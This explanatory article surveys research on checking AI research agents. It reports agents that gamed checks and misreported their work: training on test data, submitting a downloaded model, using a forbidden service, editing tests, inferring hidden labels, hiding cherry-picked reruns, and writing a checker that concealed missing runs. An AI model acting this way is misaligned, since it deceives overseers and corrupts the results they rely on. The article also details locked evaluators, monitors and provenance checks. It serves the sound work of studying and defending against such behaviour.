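Some violations look deliberate. In one run, Opus 4.6 included test problems in its training data under slightly altered names. Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished assistant model from the internet after its own training attempts failed, and wrote a code comment acknowledging this. Others look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions that the benchmark's publishers had stored under the label "train".

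The same model also broke a rule it had acknowledged. The evaluator needed a paid OpenAI service, which agents were not allowed to use for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it couldn't use the service to generate training data. Several hours and many failed attempts later, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's limited working memory. If so, a sterner warning at the start wouldn't have helped, but running the evaluator as a separate service with its own access would have.

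Two further cases show why a short list of rules isn't enough. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to target those weaknesses. This can raise the score much more than it raises general ability, even if the training data contains no test questions. Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with a different prompt format from the one the evaluator used, then relabeled the model so that the evaluator would switch formats. It mentioned this in its final message. The agent hadn't touched the evaluator, and the inspection covered only data and models.

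The penalty is also milder than it looks. Let H be the score from cheating, S the honest score and B the untrained model's score. Cheating raises the average score unless the inspector catches at least this share of cases:

(H − S) / (H − B)

On HumanEval, the untrained models average 12.8% and the official assistant versions 71.5%. An agent that could honestly reach 25% would score higher on average by submitting the official version, unless the inspector caught it about four times in five. The instructions don't mention the penalty, so it can't have deterred the agents. But anyone who ranks agents by these scores needs an inspector that catches cheating at least that often, or the ranking may reward it.

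The inspections seem fairly consistent with other methods. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) applied a separate detector to 90 runs for which PostTrainBench had published rulings. The detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the benchmark's auditors had found cheating. The record of the remaining run lacked the script that prepared its training data, so the detector could not have found the violation.

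### What a fixed benchmark and metric prevent

Some faults can arise only when the agent chooses its own test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied four pitfalls in two systems that choose their own tests, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data, accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule.

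Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets as benchmarks. The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the list included the best existing score for each dataset, and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time.

The choice of metric was arbitrary too. The systems could use two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colors. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 30 to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, and used substitutes such as its own measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the measure that made its results look better.

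To detect leaks of test data, one study flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that hasn't seen the test labels can't predict random flips, so it shouldn't score much above 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems tested had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist scored between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and its papers didn't always disclose this. The same check would work in other protocols, since a score well above the ceiling shows that something is wrong without anyone having to read the code.

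The last test showed that both systems were using test scores to choose which result to report. The researchers collected five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. After the reversal, the AI Scientist chose that experiment 32% of the time, down from 82%. It chose the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, which it had never done before. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 79% to 44%.

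| Pitfall | When humans fix the benchmark and metric | What else the protocol needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Disappears | Nothing |
| Choosing or replacing the metric | Disappears if a locked evaluator computes it | Nothing |
| Training on test data | Remains possible | A holdout the agent can't reach |
| Substituting easier data | Remains possible | An evaluator that loads the full test data itself |
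| Picking the winner by its test score | Remains | Test scores hidden until the choice is final |

Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The selection problem is likely to last longer, because it comes from showing test scores to whatever makes the choice. A stronger model might ignore the scores, but if the protocol hides them, researchers don't have to rely on that.

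### Attempts and successes in government tests

CAISI reviewed logs it had originally collected to measure the models' abilities. Its staff built a tool that used language models to search the logs for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. CAISI distinguished *solution contamination*, in which an agent finds information about the answer that it shouldn't have, from *grader gaming*, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the task.

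Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On 498 software repair tasks, o3 twice looked up a later, corrected version of the code. In five tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without a general repair, for example by removing a check that the program was failing. On 40 hacking puzzles, some of which it attempted more than once, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 once. The test with the server vulnerability was easier to exploit. Several models achieved the required effect in some other way, often on the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem was more with those tasks than with any one model.

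Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking puzzle, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests that checked their own software repairs, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. Enforcing the rules therefore kept the scores valid but did not change how the agents behaved.

In response to the review, CAISI also took its coding tests offline and rewrote the ambiguous rules, which reduced false alarms from its review tool. The tool became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task.

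### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates of rule-breaking or metric exploitation range from about 1% or less in CAISI's software repair tests to 99.7% in *RIDAR*, with a rate of 2.4% among automated alignment researchers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that gave agents machine learning tasks they could solve honestly or by a deliberately planted shortcut, falls in between.

| Study | What counts as a violation | Share of runs or tasks |
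|---|---|---|
| Siow and colleagues, all tasks | Any of 14 faults, including faults in the report | 99.7% |
| Siow and colleagues, metric-guided tasks | Exploiting the test data or evaluator | 48.3% |
| *BAITBENCH*, six agents | Improving the score illegitimately | 21 to 76% |
| Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Training on test data or using a forbidden model | 14% |
| CAISI, o4-mini on software repairs | Passing the tests without a general repair | 1% |

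Differing definitions explain part of the range. According to *BenchShield* (2026), benchmarks disagree on whether to count failed attempts, minor breaches, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates passes gained by exploiting the benchmark from other unearned passes. Counting runs with at least one violation also pushes the figure toward 100% when runs are long and the list of faults is broad. If violations occurred independently at an average of six per run, 99.8% of runs would contain at least one, so reducing the average from thirteen to six would hardly change the reported figure.

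The measured rate of cheating also depends on which runs are included. Kimi's cheating rate on *BAITBENCH* was 21% over all runs but 47% over those in which it logged at least one experiment, because an agent that does very little has few chances to cheat.

Enforcement affects the violation rate more directly, but a written rule is only weak enforcement. Adding a rule about validation to the *BAITBENCH* instructions lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38% but made no clear difference for the other five agents. A study that lets agents access the answers will find more violations than one that removes them, even with the same agents.

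Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, found spontaneous reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrowly specified ones. This is encouraging for sweeps and ablations with a locked evaluator, which are closer to the narrowly specified tasks, though MLE-Bench shows that a well-defined metric doesn't help much when the agent has access to the answers.

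Finally, detectors make mistakes. If a share p of runs contain a violation, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the clean ones, the share it flags overall is

p·s + (1 − p)·f

Luo and colleagues built a language model reviewer that did no better than guessing when given only the finished paper. When also given the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the clean ones. Such a reviewer would flag 30% of runs if none contained a violation, and 35% if a tenth did. These errors especially distort estimates of low violation rates. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, additional judges changed 7.9% of the verdicts, which is higher than some published violation rates.

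Planting opportunities to break the rules avoids much of this uncertainty, because a program can verify whether the agent took one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts this approach with audits after the fact, which always have some error rate. To measure how often agents break the rules under their own protocol, researchers can plant a decoy answer file with distinctive wrong answers in the workspace. If an agent's predictions reproduce those answers, it has used the file.

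## Checking the agent's report against its runs

An agent can run good experiments and still report them wrongly. When Siow and colleagues examined 300 trajectories, misdescribed work was the most common violation. Take again the report that the image classifier reaches 95.1% accuracy with random flipping. Even if the evaluator worked perfectly, the report can go wrong in three ways:

| Fault | Where the 95.1% came from | What would reveal it |
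|---|---|---|
| Invented number | No run produced it | A search of the result files |
| Misattributed number | A run with a different setting, or an earlier version of the code | Tracing the number to its run |
| Undisclosed selection | The best of forty runs with flipping | A list of all forty runs |

Searching the files for "95.1" catches only the invented number, because the misattributed and selected numbers both appear in the files. The selected number even comes from the right kind of run.

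### Twenty-one passes in 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on follow-ups to 15 published or recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups. Nine agents attempted all 15, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs. The agents knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. GPT-6-Astra, a language model, then judged each submission four times against an integrity checklist of about 18 items.

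Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't done. The agent presented hard-coded results as computed ones in only two submissions.

A submission failed if it missed any item, which is likely on a long checklist even when each fault is rare. But requiring only 90% of the items would have raised the number of passes to just 31, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passes.

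### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested whether the agents had made up their results by labeling 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. For each number, they looked for a recorded result that gave this value for the quantity the submission described. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they could trace 158 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but were recorded for something else, and only 6 were missing from the files.

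The sample contained more easily traced numbers than a typical paper. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Some examples:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline |
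| An average over three seeds | The result of one seed |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A value from a settings file |

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so the missing numbers weren't necessarily invented.

The judge's notes describe similar errors, such as a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. These look more like poor record-keeping than deception, though checking whether the errors tend to favor the agents' own methods would help distinguish the two. Either way, a misattributed number can reverse a conclusion, for example if the agent reports the baseline's score as its own method's.

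The labels seem reliable, since two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labeled. But both annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark, so the 81% figure may not hold elsewhere.

### How the provenance checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that traces numbers automatically, without a language model:

1. It extracts each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding words. For a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
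2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, along with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's notes, code and prose.
3. It finds every recorded value that rounds to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match the label of each recorded value.
5. It repeats the search for up to ten nearby *decoys*. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
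6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words that label a recorded value, the score is

score = (words in both C and E) / √(words in C or E × words in C)

If two sets of four words have three in common, they contain five different words in total, and the score is 3/√20 ≈ 0.67. The decoys help detect coincidental matches. If 0.4579 matches the files as well as 0.4583 does, the match for 0.4583 isn't good evidence.

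In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A checker found a recorded value of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave this match a score of 0.38, and certified the number. A result of 0.1000 in the table matched 24 recorded values, but the best match was a setting, with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and people had traced 78 of those to the right source, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84 to 97%). On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held out until they had fixed the checker's rules, 27 of 29 certified numbers were right. A simple search of the files for each value would have accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

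The checker achieves this precision at a coverage of only 23%. In a paper with 100 numerical results, it would certify about 23, of which about two would be wrong. People could probably trace 44 to 55 of the 77 left uncertified. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look, but treating it as false would usually be a mistake.

Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A sensible approach is to have the checker certify what it can, a language model sort the rest, and people review the doubtful cases.

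The checker doesn't verify that the result files are accurate. An agent could get an invented number certified by writing it into a well-labeled file, so a locked evaluator, rather than the agent, should write those files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge's checklist had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers. Opus may have reported its headline numbers correctly and been less careful with the rest, but confirming this would require hand-labeling more numbers from its papers.

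### A more lenient judge

The figure of 21 passes also depends on which model did the grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same checklist. It passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same submission again, so rerunning either judge wouldn't have revealed the disagreement. Nobody has worked out which judge was right in the disputed cases.

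Both judges also graded agents from their own companies. GPT-6-Astra passed 11 of the 15 papers written by an agent running on GPT-6-Astra. Opus was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra toward every company's agents, and most of all toward Anthropic's, though its extra leniency toward Anthropic's could be chance. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI's first place is more trustworthy than either judge's pass rate.

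### Reviewing a paper with and without its files

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer scored each manuscript out of 10. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers compared each paper with its files.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files |
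|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers looked as good as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (5.42). When reviewers also had the files, none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. The drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of the files alone, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. The manuscript reviewer was also a poor judge of human papers. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores.

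Zhang and colleagues use the term "fabricated results" for any number that disagrees with the files and any described component that is missing from the code. Many of these mismatches could be misattributions, but some results were clearly invented, such as those for baselines that Kimi Code had never run. Kimi Code spent 4.1 hours on a typical paper, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code.

A paper that matches its files can still be weak. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but 41% of its papers relied on experiments that were too small, often with a single seed or dataset. All three agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, so the percentages are probably out of date.

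### Requiring evidence for every success

A simpler safeguard is to reject any claim of success that isn't supported by a run. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave three versions of an agent system eight small tasks, such as training an image model and exporting a chart. The first version could criticize its own work but had no outside check. It reported success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of them.

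Verification required a run identifier in MLflow, a program that records machine learning experiments. The run had to have finished and produced the required files, and any required metrics had to fall within preset ranges. But the first version of the agent didn't have to log its work in MLflow, so it may have completed some of the tasks without anyone being able to tell. That is a good reason to make logging compulsory.

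The second version had to pass this check after each task. Five or six of its tasks passed (the paper gives both figures). Chen counts two others as false claims, although the check had caught them. The third version also checked the plan before each run. It rejected plans that named metrics the code didn't compute or used a placeholder instead of a run identifier. Seven tasks passed, and the system blocked the eighth before it ran. Checking the plan therefore mainly prevented wasted runs, since the check after each task was already stopping unsupported claims.

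Each version attempted each task only once, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. The method also does little to guard against misattribution. One example in the paper accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5, so the agent could report the loss from the wrong experiment and still pass.

### Best runs without disclosure

A report can mislead even when every number in it comes from the right run. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked agents to match a human discovery. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that trains a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access.

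Fable's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. Adjusting for the slowdown gives the 15% mentioned earlier, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

When Fable and Sol stopped making progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest results. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their reports, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

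The provenance checker could certify such a score, because a recorded run did produce it. Only the complete list of runs would reveal the selection.

The reports also omitted where the ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO", but its report didn't name the technique. Someone who checked only the reported numbers against the runs would miss this omission.

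### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Agents don't always oversell their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, and GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

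One agent studied how to control a language model's personality. It planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviors, but dropped the claim when an early test found no effect. Later, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its new main claim too. The other agent looked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. It concluded that its approaches didn't work. When a later experiment seemed to reverse that conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

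Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. This surprised them; 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted cherry-picking. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught them all.

Both papers were still clear rejections. The second agent had tested six signals of its own design, on data with mostly artificial changes, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Tracing the numbers would not have exposed the problem, because they were correct but did not support such a broad conclusion.

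GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed its reruns in InnovationEval, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with it, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. This may be because its task in InnovationEval was to improve a score, while in the case studies it was to answer a question that could have a negative answer. That is a guess, since the software and instructions also differed and there were only a few runs. Still, it is easy to state in the protocol that a negative result counts as a completed task.

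### What a spot check can find

Nobody has time to read the logs of a thousand runs, so reviewers check a sample. Suppose 2.4% of the runs are bad, the rate reported for the automated alignment researchers. The chance of finding at least one bad run among 100 chosen at random is

1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

This assumes the reviewer recognizes every bad run. If the reviewer recognizes only four in five, the chance falls to 86%. If all 100 checked runs are truly clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all runs are bad.

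A spot check therefore says a fair amount about the agent's general behavior but little about the winning run. A random sample of 100 out of 1,000 runs has only a 10% chance of including the winner. The winner is also more likely to be bad than a typical run, because cheating and bugs can raise scores. If a share p of runs is bad, and a bad run is k times as likely to win as a good one, then

P(winner is bad) = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

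| How many times as likely a bad run is to win | Chance that the winner is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 71% |

The reviewer has to rerun the winning configuration. The first rerun should use the saved code, the original seed, a clean copy of the data and the locked evaluator, and should roughly reproduce the reported score. Further runs of both the winner and the baseline with new seeds show how much of the lead was luck. Someone also has to read the agent's code changes, because a program that trains on the holdout will produce the same inflated score on every rerun.

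Sampling works better for the numbers in a report, because errors there seem to be more common. If a quarter of a paper's numbers are unsupported, checking ten at random has a 94% chance of catching at least one of them. Reviewers should still check every number behind the main conclusion.

Agents can do much of this reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many planted errors language models find in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026, though real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.

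An agent may also skip part of the job. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. A simple program can compare the files an agent opened with those it was supposed to read.

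### What a checkable report contains

Every number in the report needs provenance. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes an interface in which a reviewer clicks on a sentence and sees the corresponding code, command, log and metric. A plain text file can hold the same information. For the flipping experiment, an entry might look like this:

```
claim:          mean accuracy with flipping, 94.6%
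runs:           041, 042, 043, 044, 045
seeds:          1, 2, 3, 4, 5
scores:         94.3, 94.9, 94.5, 94.8, 94.5
code version:   3f9c2a1
evaluator hash: 88d07e
calculated by:  average.py
other runs of this configuration: 046 (crashed, out of memory)
```

A program can use the run identifiers to look up the five scores and recalculate the average. It is better still to have a program insert the numbers into the report directly, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect would remove most of the misattributions they found. The result files then need descriptive labels, because nobody can match a number labeled "x1" to a sentence. Someone still has to check that the sentence around the number describes the right experiment.

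The report should list the seeds of all runs, including those left out of the average. If the agent ran forty seeds and averaged the best five, the entry above would look the same except for its last line. The report should also state the rule for choosing which results to present. Ding and colleagues say a reviewer should be able to inspect this rule and the points at which people intervened.

The same list should include failed and abandoned runs, with the reason for each. A program outside the agent's control should write the list and compare it with the runs that the protocol requires. In one project described by Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own completion checker, which reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent had built the checker from its list of launched runs, which omitted four runs in the original plan.

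Finally, the report needs the exact code for each run, including the data preparation, settings and installed package versions. The final version of the program isn't enough, because an agent that edits its code between runs may have produced the baseline with one version and the best result with another. Saving a copy before every run takes little storage and lets the reviewer rerun both.

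## Alignment experiments run by AI on benchmarks humans chose

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program published two studies in which people chose the problem, the models, the benchmarks and the rules, and AI agents invented and tested the training methods. This left people with less control over the work than they have in a sweep or an ablation.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

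People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, with a weak language model standing in for the human. The weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model with about eight times as many parameters learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to avoid learning the errors and do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

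The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code with one another and sent their predictions to an evaluator on another machine, which returned only a score.

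The comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers per hour of work. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 110 hours, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents' 0.97 also partly reflects their unlimited submissions, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into search data.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

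A better test is whether the methods work on other data. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

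The 0.94 result is good evidence that at least one method captured something general about learning from a weak teacher. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a large commercial model. The team tested that separately on Claude Sonnet 4.

For that test, the team used a method that prompts the untrained strong model, in several wordings, for its preference between two replies. It then estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each kind of example and combines both sources into corrected labels. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Claude's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect their way of eliciting them was too simple.

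Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it at 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. Another method might have done better, but so far there is no evidence that any of them helps at production scale.

### Gaming that nobody predicted

The agents also engaged in reward hacking:

- They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the teacher's labels.
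- They ran the computer programs to see whether they worked.
- They trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They inferred some of the test labels from the way the evaluator's score responded to their submissions.

Running a program to find out whether it works, though ordinarily sensible, defeated the purpose of this experiment, which was to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The metric could not distinguish answers learned from the teacher from answers found by running the program.

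Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, which depends on people recognizing the tricks.

A held-out test set doesn't necessarily reveal this kind of gaming either. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on the harder questions Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalization, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. The team therefore recommends testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

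### A stricter protocol for ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a protocol that closes several of these loopholes. They chose ten kinds of language model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each kind, they gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

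Each attempt goes through these steps:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper that explains the method, the data and the settings, and why they should work. The system freezes the paper before any result exists.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or train on answers from the agent or any larger model. Another monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
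4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result. It refuses any code that the monitors haven't approved, and editing approved code cancels the approval.

The agent submits a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it can't use the evaluator to work out individual test labels the way the agents in April did. It also can't invent a new rationale after seeing the score, because the paper is frozen, although the one in the paper may still be wrong.

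Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. With scores between 0 and 1, the evaluator computes how much of the gap to a perfect score the training has closed:

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then takes the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

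Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary. When agents could see their score on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap on another by 12%. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each improved their score on the benchmark they could see but gained almost nothing on average on the others. These results strongly support using several benchmarks, at least for prompt injection and jailbreaks.

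### Results on the ten failures

The agents made progress on every failure, though the amounts varied widely. The results below come from Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Size of the larger test model, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
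| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark as a holdout, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to the holdout data. The leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if the agents had only learned to score well on the visible ones.

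However, the hidden benchmarks are fairly similar to the visible ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests of the same mechanism. For deception, the tests measure whether a model lies under pressure, and a different test would be needed for lying on instruction. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmark is a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already optimizing.

The team also retrained larger models with the agents' methods, and the gains held up. In four cases, the larger model came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the method depended on a quirk of the original model. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

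Finally, the team used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model improvises difficult conversations with the model under test and another rates its worst behavior. The trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length. This audit is the most independent of the tests because the team hadn't used Petri to choose anything, whereas it had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. The auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may miss the same failures.

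### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

To provide a human baseline, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents.

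But the researchers submitted written proposals and never saw a result. The geometric mean penalizes first attempts heavily, since an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero. An agent that scored zero could look at its score on each benchmark and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

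Anthropic's summary makes the automated researchers' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% averages the best methods from several searches, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The summary also reports that the automated researchers' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

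Those two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, and suggest having agents find promising methods for people to refine. The costs support that division of labor, since five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in language model use, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

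The human ideas didn't help the agents either. The agents did about as well in 30 searches that started from a human idea as in 30 that didn't. Giving each of five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the agents converged again within about 20 methods.

This seems to conflict with the April study, in which nine agents with different starting directions did much better than nine without them. The April comparison had one team in each condition, while the August test of varied ideas had seven, so the August result is more reliable for its own task. The tasks and models also differed, and both results could be right.

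### The best of 150 scores

Each winning method is the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upward. They don't estimate the size of the bias. For a rough estimate, suppose a benchmark has 200 test examples, about the average in the study, and training raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 75%. The share of the gap closed would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points due to chance in the choice of examples. For the geometric mean of three such benchmarks, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points. The best of 150 equally good methods would therefore score about 9 points too high.

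The real bias from this source is probably smaller, because every method is tested on the same examples, but lucky training runs add to it. Either way, luck can't account for most of the 82% on deception, though it could easily determine which of several good methods ranks first.

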